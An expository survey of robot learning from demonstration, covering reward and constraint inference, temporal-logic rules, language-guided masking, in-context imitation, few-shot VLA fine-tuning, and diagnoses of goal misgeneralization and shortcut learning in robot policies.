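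Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that it is risky for a robot to assume its user is teaching. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal by an equally good path over grass or pavement, and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who is just doing the task, is equally likely to take either path, while a pedagogic person, who is teaching, always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

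Suppose the person takes the pavement and the robot started with an even prior. A literal robot, which assumes a literal person, puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 67%. A pedagogic robot, which assumes a teacher, is certain that it is, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. The pedagogic robot may be wrong despite its certainty if the person was literal. When the person was teaching, the literal robot is right but less sure than it could be.

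Milli and Dragan prove that the asymmetry is general. Whenever the person and the robot share a goal, the four possible pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

| Person | Robot | Why this pair does at least as well as the one below |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | The pedagogic robot responds in the best possible way to a pedagogic person |
| Pedagogic | Literal | By assumption, teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it |
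| Literal | Literal | The literal robot responds in the best possible way to a literal person |
| Literal | Pedagogic | Ranks last |

Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they are not, and it can be much worse.

They then tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, though the difference was not significant. The theory had predicted that the pedagogic robot would do best with these people. One reason it didn't is that people vary, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those who had been asked to teach.

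This variation explains only part of the result. In simulations where 30% of the teachers acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways. A more accurate model of the teachers did not solve the problem either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better yet lead to worse inferences about what they want.

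The two papers together suggest that it makes sense for the user to try to teach and for the robot to interpret the demonstration literally, although people moving through a grid on a screen may behave differently from people moving a heavy robot arm. In the coffee task, the user could help by exaggerating the detour round the laptop. That would work less well if the robot had a feature for path length, because it might infer that the user likes long routes.

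### Limits the user never crossed

A reward function suits preferences that a user would trade against each other. The coffee task consists mainly of limits that the user does not want to trade for anything, such as staying at least 20 cm from the laptop. In the first mug example, the level route round the laptop scored only 0.35 higher than the level route over it. If the score also included a penalty of 0.4 for the time the detour takes, the robot would carry the coffee over the keyboard. Some available route also always scores highest, even if every route is bad, whereas there may be no route that satisfies all the limits, in which case the robot should leave the mug where it is.

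In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) infer such limits, or constraints, from good routes that the user never took. The robot starts with a known reward, such as reaching the goal quickly, and works out how likely each route would be if nothing were forbidden. It then looks for the constraint that rules out the routes with the highest total probability while still allowing every demonstration.

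Suppose a robot's model includes no constraints and predicts that users will carry the mug over the laptop 60% of the time, round the near side 30% and round the far side 10%. The user then carries it round the near side three times.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of one near-side pass | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.7% |
| Far side | 33% | 3.7% |
| Over the laptop | 75% | 42% |
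| Both | 100% | 100% |

The demonstrations are far more probable if the route over the laptop is forbidden than if the far side is. They are most probable if both are forbidden, even though this user would accept either side. In general, adding a constraint that no demonstration breaks never makes the demonstrations less probable, so someone has to decide how many constraints the robot may add.

The method also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint perfectly. If the user wants the mug at least 20 cm from the laptop but lets it drift to 15 cm on one pass, the robot can't learn any limit stricter than 15 cm. In the Bayesian example, a lapse only lowered the robot's belief. This is a serious weakness because lay users' hands often slip, and Scobee and Sastry propose relaxing the requirement in future work.

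A more recent method estimates the limits as numbers. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, track a few points on each object with a depth camera and assume that people move these points as little as the constraints allow. For a minimum distance between a point $p$ on one object and the centre $c$ of another, three of their conditions are:

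$$\rho-\|p-c\|^2\le 0, \qquad \lambda\,\big(\rho-\|p-c\|^2\big)=0, \qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

$\rho$ is the square of the minimum distance, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the limit pushes the path away from the route the person would otherwise have taken. The first condition requires the path to respect the limit. The second allows $\lambda$ to be positive only where the path is exactly at the limit. The third rules out negative values of $\lambda$, because a minimum distance can only push the path away from an object. The software searches for values of $\rho$ and $\lambda$ that make the demonstrated paths as close as possible to the most economical ones. A similar formula sets how far an object may tilt.

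In the three passes of the coffee task, the mug never came closer than 24 cm to the laptop, so the distance limit can be no larger than that. Only a limit would explain why the user went around the laptop, so the software would probably estimate a value close to 24 cm. The true limit is 20 cm, so the robot would keep the mug slightly farther away than necessary.

Nothing in the demonstrations indicates that the mug must stay at least 40 cm from the person. The mug never came closer than 45 cm, and the user did not bend the path to avoid the person. Qiu and colleagues discard constraints that never affect the path, to avoid restricting the robot unnecessarily. This makes sense for a fruit bowl, but here it would drop a condition the user cares about.

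A robot needs to see the user come up against a limit to learn it. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), the software therefore chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration based on where its estimate of the limits is still uncertain. On a seven-jointed arm, this located unknown obstacles more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. In the coffee task, it might mean asking the user to start with the mug on the other side of the seated person. But the software generated the demonstrations in these experiments, so the results do not show how well lay users would respond to such requests.

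The 2026 method can also learn different constraints for different stages of a task, which is an advantage for household tasks. From a video of a person turning a hammer and inserting it into place, it learned distance and orientation constraints for three stages and where each stage began. In simulation and on hardware, it was safer and more successful than the methods Qiu and colleagues compared it with.

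### Rules about the order of steps

Some goals depend on the order of steps. Scobee and Sastry note that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot always express "do this before that". Suppose a user wants the robot to rinse a mug before filling it. A full mug looks the same whether or not anyone rinsed it, so the robot can't score the two cases differently unless a designer adds a record of past steps to the state.

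Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, infer rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. They combine three kinds of statement, about what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must come before something else. Part of a rule for setting a table might be:

$$\mathbf G(\text{hands clear of centrepiece})\ \wedge\ \mathbf F(\text{bowl placed})\ \wedge\ (\neg\,\text{bowl placed}\ \mathbf U\ \text{plate placed})$$

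$\mathbf G$ means "always", $\mathbf F$ means "eventually", $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\mathbf U$ means "until". The last part requires the bowl to stay off the table until the plate is there.

The robot again uses Bayes' rule, but to infer rules instead of weights. A demonstration is stronger evidence for a rule it satisfies when that rule has more conditions, because a condition that nobody required is assumed to hold by chance only half the time. If a demonstration satisfies two rules, one with $N_1$ conditions and one with $N_2$, it multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $2^{N_1-N_2}$. A rule that the demonstration breaks gets a small probability instead of zero.

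This makes it possible to reject rules that are too broad, which correct demonstrations cannot strictly eliminate. In the coffee task, eight rules remained after the fourth, varied pass, including the intended rule, which has three conditions, and an empty rule, which has none. Each of the four passes satisfies both rules and multiplies the odds of the intended rule over the empty one by $2^3=8$, so together they multiply the odds by 4,096.

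The same arithmetic favours rules that are too narrow when demonstrations do not vary. All five candidate conditions held in the first three passes, so each of those passes multiplies the odds of the five-condition rule over the intended one by 4, or 64 in total. The extra conditions did not hold in the fourth pass, so the odds then favour the intended rule. Chance also describes some conditions poorly, since people keep a mug level out of habit far more than half the time.

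Shah and colleagues tested the method on 71 demonstrations in which six people set a table with up to eight items. The correct rule required people to place the items needed for the meal, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The inferred rules shared over 90% of their conditions with the correct rule, counting both missing and extra conditions as differences.

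The result depended partly on the prior. With one prior, the correct rule was always among the robot's top five candidates. With another, which favoured longer sequences, the top candidate after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to come before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but people had followed it in all but four demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues point out that an unnecessary condition of this kind does not produce a wrongly set table. It could still be a nuisance at home, where the robot might not put out the spoons because the forks are in the dishwasher. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) discuss a similar case, in which a teacher always puts dishes on the table before cutlery. This could be a coincidence or a social convention, so they have the robot allow for both possibilities when it plans.

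### What each form can express

| Form | Example | Expresses well | Expresses badly | Readability for a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Laptop distance has weight 1, uprightness has weight 2 | Trade-offs between preferences | Firm limits, order of past steps | Poor, because a weight means little without the units and the other weights |
| Constraint | Stay at least 24 cm from the laptop | Firm limits, tasks the robot should refuse | Preferences among permitted routes | Good, because each limit makes sense alone |
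| Temporal rule | Place the plate before the bowl | Order, steps the robot must complete | Matters of degree | Good if the rule is short |

Readability matters because a lay user who can see the mistake may be able to correct it. Someone who reads "fork before spoon" can say that the order is irrelevant, but few people could tell whether the weight on uprightness should be 2 or 0.5. Shah and colleagues expect a system that can state its rules to be more transparent than one that only imitates. This seems right for a handful of rules, but eight items on the table make 28 pairs whose order the robot might restrict, and a user may not read a long list carefully.

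A temporal rule can also contain a limit, such as "always keep the mug at least 20 cm from the laptop". In Shah and colleagues' method, someone has to supply that condition, including the number, before the robot can consider it. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 method can estimate the number. For a household task with both limits and a required order, a robot would probably need to combine the two methods and use a reward function to choose among the movements they allow.

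## Filling the gaps with language and pretrained models

After four passes with the coffee mug, eight rules still fitted the demonstrations, and further correct passes could not have ruled any of them out. But if the user says "Keep it level, and away from the laptop and people", the robot can discard seven of the eight, though it still has to work out what distance counts as "away".

Outside knowledge can also come from a pretrained model, a neural network already trained on a large amount of other data. A network trained on text has learned a good deal about what people usually want near laptops, and one trained on many robot tasks has learned how people usually handle mugs and drawers.

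### Using an instruction to decide what matters

Masked IRL, which Hwang and colleagues developed for their mug task, combines demonstrations with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model uses the instruction to produce a mask, a list that marks each of the 19 numbers in a row of data with a 1 if it is relevant to the instruction and a 0 if it isn't. For the laptop instruction, the correct mask keeps only the positions of the arm's tip and the laptop.

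The software then trains a network to score states, using the noisily rational model, and adds a penalty for relying on irrelevant numbers:

$$L = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda \sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\big|$$

$L_{\text{IRL}}$ is small when the reward function makes the demonstrations probable. Here $r(s\mid\ell)$ is the reward for state $s$ under instruction $\ell$, and $m_j$ is the mask's entry for number $j$. The state $s^{(j)}$ is $s$ with random noise between 0 and 1 in number $j$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

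For example, suppose the user happened to keep the mug's handle towards the window on every pass, and the network has started to reward this. If the reward changes by 0.6 for each unit of one rotation number, noise averaging 0.5 changes it by 0.3. Training reduces that change, so the reward stops depending on where the handle points. But because the instruction mentions only the laptop, the mask drops all the rotation numbers, and training also discourages the reward from depending on whether the mug is upright. This user does care about that, and about the person at the table, whose position the mask also drops.

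A simpler method is to delete the irrelevant numbers from the data. Hwang and colleagues found that this did poorly with masks from a language model, probably because a wrong mask permanently removes information. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistake in the mask.

In simulation, the software generated demonstrations by randomly bending shortest paths. The network learned from 40 preferences and adapted to 30 new ones. The researchers scored the network by how often it picked the better of two unseen movements. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, while using up to 4.7 times less data. It did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. A household user would benefit from this only if someone had already collected demonstrations of many other preferences.

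The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm, using 1,200 kinesthetic demonstrations of 50 preferences. Two experts gave all the demonstrations, so the test does not show how well the method handles lay users' mistakes. The robot chose from a set of recorded movements, and the researchers measured how far its choice fell short of the best one. With masks from the language model, the shortfall was 44.8% smaller than for a network that received the instruction but no mask. With perfect masks, it was 59.4% smaller, so errors in the language model's masks reduced the benefit.

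### Using the demonstration to clarify the instruction

People often leave out part of what they mean. A user who says "Stay away" omits the object, and one who says "Laptop" omits whether the robot should approach it or avoid it. Hwang and colleagues give a language model the vague instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points, then ask it why the two paths differ. If the shortest path crosses the laptop and the user went around it, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop".

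In the coffee task, the detour round the near side of the laptop also takes the mug further from the person on the far side, so the demonstration could plausibly mean "keep away from the laptop" or "keep away from the person". The software can keep more than one reading, but it treats them as alternatives, even though both apply in this household.

The researchers tested this step on six simulated preferences, which were to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. The correct instruction was among the model's suggestions 76.4% of the time. They also compared the resulting masks with correct ones:

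| Instruction | Share of the numbers kept that were relevant | Share of the relevant numbers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Vague, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |

Keeping an irrelevant number lets the robot learn a spurious correlation, while dropping a relevant one trains it to ignore something the user cares about. Clarifying the instructions greatly reduced the first kind of error but had little effect on the second. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions did 21.4% better than the unmasked network did with vague ones. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

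Hwang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write the masks, and newer models would probably write better ones. However, even a better model would have no information about a wish that the user neither mentioned nor demonstrated.

Some systems rely on language without any new demonstration. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) steers a pretrained diffusion policy, or a similar network, without changing its weights. A vision-language model locates the relevant objects, divides the instruction into stages and writes a short program that scores movements at each stage. As the policy generates a movement, the software nudges it toward a higher score. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, this raised success on long tasks by up to 31 percentage points over earlier ways of steering a policy. The score depends entirely on how the vision-language model interprets the instruction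 and the scene, so when an instruction is vague, the method has no further information about what that particular user meant.

### One or two demonstrations as input

Adapting a pretrained robot policy to a new task usually means fine-tuning it, which continues its training on demonstrations of that task. *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple* (2026) notes that most existing policies still need this for each new task. In-context imitation avoids fine-tuning by feeding the demonstrations into the network together with the robot's view of the current scene, so the robot can attempt the task as soon as the user lets go of the arm.

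In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) trained such a network almost entirely on invented tasks. A simulator picks random points on or near random objects and moves a virtual gripper between them, sometimes with an object attached. It then repeats the sequence with the objects in new places, and the network learns to predict one repetition from the others. Few of these sequences would be useful in a home, but the gripper's movement keeps the same relation to the objects across repetitions. The network therefore learns from data much the same assumption that designers build into task-parameterized mixture models.

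The researchers gave a real robot arm two kinesthetic demonstrations of each of 16 everyday tasks, such as putting a kettle on a stove, and then moved the objects. The robot succeeded in 88.75% of attempts, compared with 34% to 41% for three other in-context methods trained on the same data.

When the test object also had a new shape, one demonstration was much less informative. On four tasks, such as placing a mug on a plate, each demonstration used a different object, and success was 40% after one demonstration, 52.5% after two, 85% after three and 90% after four. When every demonstration used the same object, those after the second gave no clear benefit. This fits the earlier finding that varied demonstrations rule out more candidate tasks than repeated ones.

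The network receives the shapes of objects but not their colours, so it would always take the demonstration with the green ball to be about balls rather than green things. For the same reason, it could not learn a rule about a red-handled knife if the other knives had the same shape. *ContextFlow* (2026) points out that the network also needs separate software to pick out the relevant objects.

Whether a network uses its demonstration properly depends a good deal on its training. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) found that the number of different training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. A network trained on 2,000 simulated drawing tasks could copy a new drawing from one human demonstration, with 80.7% less error than a network that saw only the finished picture. The demonstration helped because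 it contained every stroke, which the network followed step by step.

But when the researchers trained a network on only three ways of folding laundry, instructions worked better than demonstrations. The robot made the correct fold in 74 of 75 attempts with instructions and in 59 of 75 with demonstrations. In six of the 25 attempts at a bottom-up fold with demonstrations, it folded the right sleeve instead. A network trained on only three tasks probably has little need to process a demonstration in detail. *POIL* (2026) similarly notes that a pretrained one-shot method generalizes only as far as its training data allow.

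### Finding a similar demonstration and replaying it

Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, use pretrained models only to recognize objects and replay the movement itself. Their system, MT3, works as follows:

1. The user names the task, such as "open bottle", and the software finds the stored demonstrations with that name.
2. Among these, it picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in front of the robot.
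3. It estimates how the object has moved since the demonstration and brings the gripper to the corresponding starting position.
4. It replays the recorded movement from there.

Dreczkowski and colleagues used MT3 to teach a robot 1,000 tasks in 17 hours, with one demonstration each. In a smaller comparison, MT3 with three demonstrations per task did better than a neural network that learned whole movements from 50. The researchers expect such networks to overtake MT3 eventually, because MT3 cannot combine what it learns from different demonstrations.

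MT3 assumes that only the last part of a movement matters, so the demonstrator starts recording when the gripper is already in position. This suits opening a bottle, but it would omit most of the coffee task. The recording would begin with the mug beside the coaster, and a motion planner would choose the path there, so the data would not include the detour round the laptop.

Most of MT3's failures had other causes. The researchers attributed 23.9% to misjudging how an object had moved, 22.3% to retrieving the wrong demonstration and 19.5% to failing to separate the object from its surroundings. For instance, the software sometimes got a kettle's orientation backwards because the spout is small compared with the body.

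### Fine-tuning with a small budget

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) fine-tuned six of these models on four simulated sets of ten tasks each. On the set that varies the layout of objects, five models succeeded in 97% to 99% of attempts after training on all 432 demonstrations. After training on only 50, or about five per task, the same five succeeded in 31% to 94% of attempts.

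π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, performed best. On the set with the longest tasks, it reached 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, while its predecessor reached 49.8% with 100. But newer models were not always better. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 learned from fewer demonstrations than two later versions on three of the four sets, even though the later versions are stronger without fine-tuning. A manufacturer that wants a robot to learn from a few demonstrations therefore has to test for that directly.

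*Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (Heppert, Nguyen and Valada, 2026) describes Real2Gen, which turns one human demonstration into many. It reconstructs the task in simulation, where a programmed expert repeats it as often as necessary. Across three tasks, this raised success by an average of 26.6% over a recent alternative. However, the extra demonstrations all depend on the software's interpretation of the original, so they will repeat any mistake it makes about the task.

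| Source | Demonstrations and who gave them | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vosylius and Johns | 2 per task, by the researchers | 16 real tasks, objects moved | 88.75% |
| Vosylius and Johns | 4 per task, by the researchers | 4 real tasks, new objects | 90% |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | 1 per task, by the researchers | 1,000 real tasks, objects moved | 78.25% |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | None with the test object | 100 real tasks, new objects | 68% |
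| Chand and Villa Floran, best model | 50 for ten tasks, from an existing dataset | 10 simulated tasks, varied layouts | 94% |

These tests differ too much in difficulty to rank the methods by their percentages. They do show that a pretrained robot can learn many ordinary tasks from five or fewer demonstrations by a competent person. Success meant completing a standard task, such as opening a box, so the tests do not show whether a robot would follow an unusual requirement about how to do it.

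### The Imitator Game

A stricter test is whether a robot can work out the goal of a demonstration and achieve it in a scene where copying would fail. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the task in its own scene. There are four levels of difference between the robot's scene and the person's. The table uses the paper's example of making tea.

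| Level | The robot's scene | What the robot can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects in the same places | The movement itself |
| L1 | The tea bag is in front instead of on the right | The final state of each object |
| L2 | Loose tea leaves replace the tea bag | The task of making tea |
| L3 | There is no tea, only matcha powder to mix in | The purpose, by a different method |

The levels resemble Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's distinction between matching actions, states and goals. The robot is not given the level, so it has to infer from the video and its own scene how much of the demonstration it can still copy.

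Zhou and colleagues collected more than 20,000 pairs of human videos and robot recordings, covering over 50 tasks in settings such as homes, restaurants and hospitals. They used the pairs to train 15 versions of nine existing models. Some of these take the video as input, but the vision-language-action models take text, so they were given a detailed, human-checked description of the video.

The tests used five tasks from the training data and five new ones, each at all four levels. Every model attempted each task ten times per level in simulation. Four of the models also attempted each task five times per level on a real two-armed robot, and ten volunteers judged those results without knowing the model or the level.

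On new tasks in simulation, the best model succeeded 13% of the time when given only the human video or its description. On the real robot, the strongest model, XSkill, succeeded 29% of the time with the earlier training alone. Ten robot demonstrations of each new task helped a great deal, especially when combined with the earlier training. On the real robot, XSkill succeeded 28% of the time with the ten demonstrations alone and 49% with both.

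The next table gives the average success of the four models on the real robot.

| Tasks | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 54% | 55% | 54% | 39% |
| New, after ten robot demonstrations | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |
| New, with only the human video or its description | 21% | 21% | 17% | 22% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that using a different object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but in the last row L3 was no harder than the other levels. If the robots' main difficulty were inferring the purpose, that difficulty should have been clearest when they had no examples to copy.

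The researchers gave the robots the same amount of training at every level, so in the first two rows the robots had already seen examples with the substitute object. The lower success at L3 may therefore partly be due to objects that are harder to handle. In one L3 task, robots picked up a remote control convincingly but put it in the wrong place, failed to lift it high enough or dropped it too early. Only putting it in the wrong place looks like a mistake about the goal. Each task had just one substitution, so the result for new tasks at L3 is based on five substitutions.

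Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 45 raised success at L3 after ten demonstrations from 23% to 36%, although success there stayed lower than at the other levels. With only the video, XSkill's success on new tasks rose from 24% to 33%. π0.5, which received the written description instead, stayed at about 4%. The written descriptions may leave out something important, but π0.5 also had basic trouble controlling the arm, such as closing the gripper too soon.

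These results come from human video, not kinesthetic teaching. Kinesthetic teaching largely avoids the correspondence problem, so a pretrained robot might do better with it at L0 and L1, where movement matters most. The benefit at L3 is less clear, because a recording of the arm reveals even less about the purpose than a video does.

### What people usually want and what this user wants

There is a good case for strong assumptions about what people want, because most users would be annoyed to have to show a robot that coffee should stay in the mug. The objection is that a pretrained model supplies a typical user's intention, which may differ from that of the person guiding the robot's arm.

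A simulation experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They set up a scene for a familiar task but gave the robot a video of an unrelated one. A model called ACT completed the familiar task 81% of the time with the correct video and 30% of the time with the wrong one. It had apparently learned to do what people usually do in that scene. Not every model does this, as the success rate of another model, Diffusion Policy, fell from 67% to zero. Pretrained models sometimes ignore spoken or written instructions in a similar way.

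Hwang and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Three of their six preferences were for staying close to something, and one of these was for staying close to the laptop, which few people carrying coffee would want. A language model that ignored the demonstrations and gave its most likely reading of each vague instruction would have been right in five of the 12 cases, or 42%. The actual figure was 76.4%, which is far higher even allowing for the occasional second suggestion, so the demonstrations must have influenced the answers. However, the demonstrations were simulated and each showed only one preference, and a lay user's demonstrations would be harder to interpret.

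Suppose two owners in 100 object to putting a particular red-handled knife in the dishwasher. Those who object wash it by hand 90% of the time, and the others do so 30% of the time, because they happen to be at the sink. Each time an owner demonstrates washing the knife by hand, the odds that this owner objects triple.

A robot that starts with the correct estimate of 2% reaches only 6% after one demonstration and needs four to get above 50%, while one that starts at 50% reaches 75% after one. If each of the 100 owners washes or loads the knife once, the second robot will wrongly conclude that about 29 of them object. The first will be wrong only about the two owners who have a rule to teach.

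Strong assumptions therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but concentrate them on people with unusual wishes. That is a poor outcome for a robot that learns from its owner mainly because households differ. The problem is smaller if the robot keeps track of its uncertainty. At 6%, it should still wash the knife by hand if ruining the knife would be more than about 16 times as bad as washing it by hand unnecessarily.

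Many pretrained policies, however, output movements rather than probabilities of this kind. Their assumptions come from whatever was common in the training data, and a designer cannot easily make them strong for spilled coffee and weak for kitchen rules. An owner with an unusual rule would have to give more demonstrations or state the rule in words, but an owner who doesn't realize the rule is unusual won't think to state it.

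## When the robot learns a different goal

A robot that fills the gaps in its demonstrations with assumptions can do the wrong task well. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that had learned to pack groceries. When researchers told it to put a stuffed yak in a large box, it packed a bag of chips instead in 11 of 20 trials.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system acts competently in a new scene but toward a goal other than the intended one, even though its training examples were correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. In one video game, the program was rewarded for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end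 of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

In another game, the program learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. As with the green ball, training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered.

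Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any kind of learning, including learning from examples.

### Telling it apart from other failures

Suppose again that a fruit bowl always stood behind the coaster during teaching. If someone then moves the coaster but not the bowl, the robot might fail in several ways.

| What the robot does | Cause | Kind of failure |
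|---|---|---|
| Carries the mug safely to the old spot in front of the bowl | The demonstrations were correct but did not show that the coaster mattered | Goal misgeneralization |
| Heads for the coaster but tips the mug on the way | The robot lacks the skill for the new movement | Clumsiness, or capability failure |
| Carries the mug over the laptop to the coaster | The user did this by mistake while teaching | Faulty demonstration |
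| Rushes to the coaster and spills the coffee | The designer's reward counts only speed | Badly written reward |

When a user never moves the coaster, each pass is still right for its scene, so the demonstration is not faulty in this sense.

To tell these failures apart, a tester can change one factor at a time and see whether the robot still acts competently and what goal it pursues. The robot in the first row, for example, might be following the bowl or returning to a fixed spot on the table. The tester could put the coaster back and move only the bowl. If the mug ends up in front of the bowl again, the robot is following the bowl.

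Moving a suspected cue is more informative than removing it. A robot that has learned to follow the bowl will go wherever the bowl goes, which reveals the mistake. If the bowl is gone, the robot has nothing to follow and may flounder, which looks like clumsiness rather than a mistaken goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues also require that the program be capable of the intended task in the new scene, because otherwise its failure may only reflect a lack of skill. They count a program as capable if a little extra training would let it do the task well, though they call this definition provisional.

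### How a robot picks up the wrong cue

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a formal condition for this kind of mistake. Let $u$ stand for the relevant factors in a scene, such as the position of the coaster, and $v$ for the irrelevant ones, such as the position of the bowl. The right action depends only on $u$. The risk arises when the two are dependent in the training data:

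$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v)\neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

Knowing $v$ then helps to predict $u$, and therefore the right action. This is a spurious correlation, and a policy can use it without making any errors on the training data. Xing and colleagues measure its strength by:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

The entropy $H$ is the average number of bits needed to specify a factor. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one factor provides about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each completely determines the other.

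For example, suppose half the demonstrations show one object from camera A and the other half show a second object from camera B. Specifying the object takes one bit, specifying the camera takes one bit, and knowing the camera is enough to identify the object, so the measure is $2\times1/(1+1)=1$. Now suppose someone doubles the data by adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed equally often from each camera. Specifying the object then takes 1.5 bits and specifying the camera still takes one, but knowing the camera provides only half a bit of information about the object. The measure falls to $2\times0.5/2.5=0.4$.

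Xing and colleagues ran much the same experiment on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two objects, each with its own camera view and instruction. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera's view, the robot carried out the first instruction. With views swapped in this way, it succeeded 20% of the time and scored 0.6 on a human-assessed measure of how much the view led it to do the wrong task. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both views raised success to 75% and reduced the score to zero.

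This condition does not cover a user who leaves everything in place. A factor that never changes is independent of every other factor, so there is no correlation to measure, but the demonstrations are still ambiguous.

Causal confusion occurs when a policy treats a spurious correlation as the reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two programs that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first program learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recordings very well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking. The second program drives better despite having less information.

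De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving experiment with the same pattern. A program that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not, but it collided about twice as often. Good predictions on held-out recordings are weak evidence that a robot has learned the right thing, because the misleading cue is usually in those recordings too.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a common form of causal confusion in which the misleading cue is the previous action. Kinesthetic demonstrations seem especially prone to this because a person moves the robot's arm slowly and smoothly, so repeating the previous action predicts nearly every recorded movement.

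Causal confusion does not always lead to a wrong goal. A car that fails to brake because a light is off, for example, is not competently pursuing any goal. A spurious correlation may also cause no confusion, because the network may learn the right cue instead. Langosco and colleagues expect programs to tend to learn whichever goal is easier. Xing and colleagues suggest that robots often ignore instructions because the scenes in their training data differ more in appearance than the instructions do in wording, and networks tend to learn larger differences first.

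### Robots that did a different task

Xing and colleagues also tested three robot models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings from many separate projects. In simulation, they told the models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently carried out "pick up the coke" instead, a task that appears only in another part.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this kind of failure more systematically. They gave vision-language-action models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and instead completed the task it had practised in that scene in 60.9%. For another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

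The researchers then removed the object used in the practised task. On one set of instructions, π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. It could evidently already do many of these tasks, so it meets Shah, Varma and colleagues' requirement. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 1.1% to 14.4%. It may well have lacked the skill for most of the new tasks, so it is a less certain case.

The models rarely needed the instructions during training, because the scene usually indicated the task. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tests, and π0.5 in 51.7%. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with them.

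Two robots can also make the same mistake for different reasons. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where six models first closed the gripper. Five almost always closed it where the requested object had been, which was now the other object's position. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the requested object in 42 of 200 attempts.

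That could mean that the models were repeating whatever task went with the scene, or that they had linked the object's name to a place. To find out which, the researchers left the original scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three models still went to the place for the original task, so they were repeating the task that went with the scene. π0, π0.5 and a related model had linked the name to a place, since they mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes.

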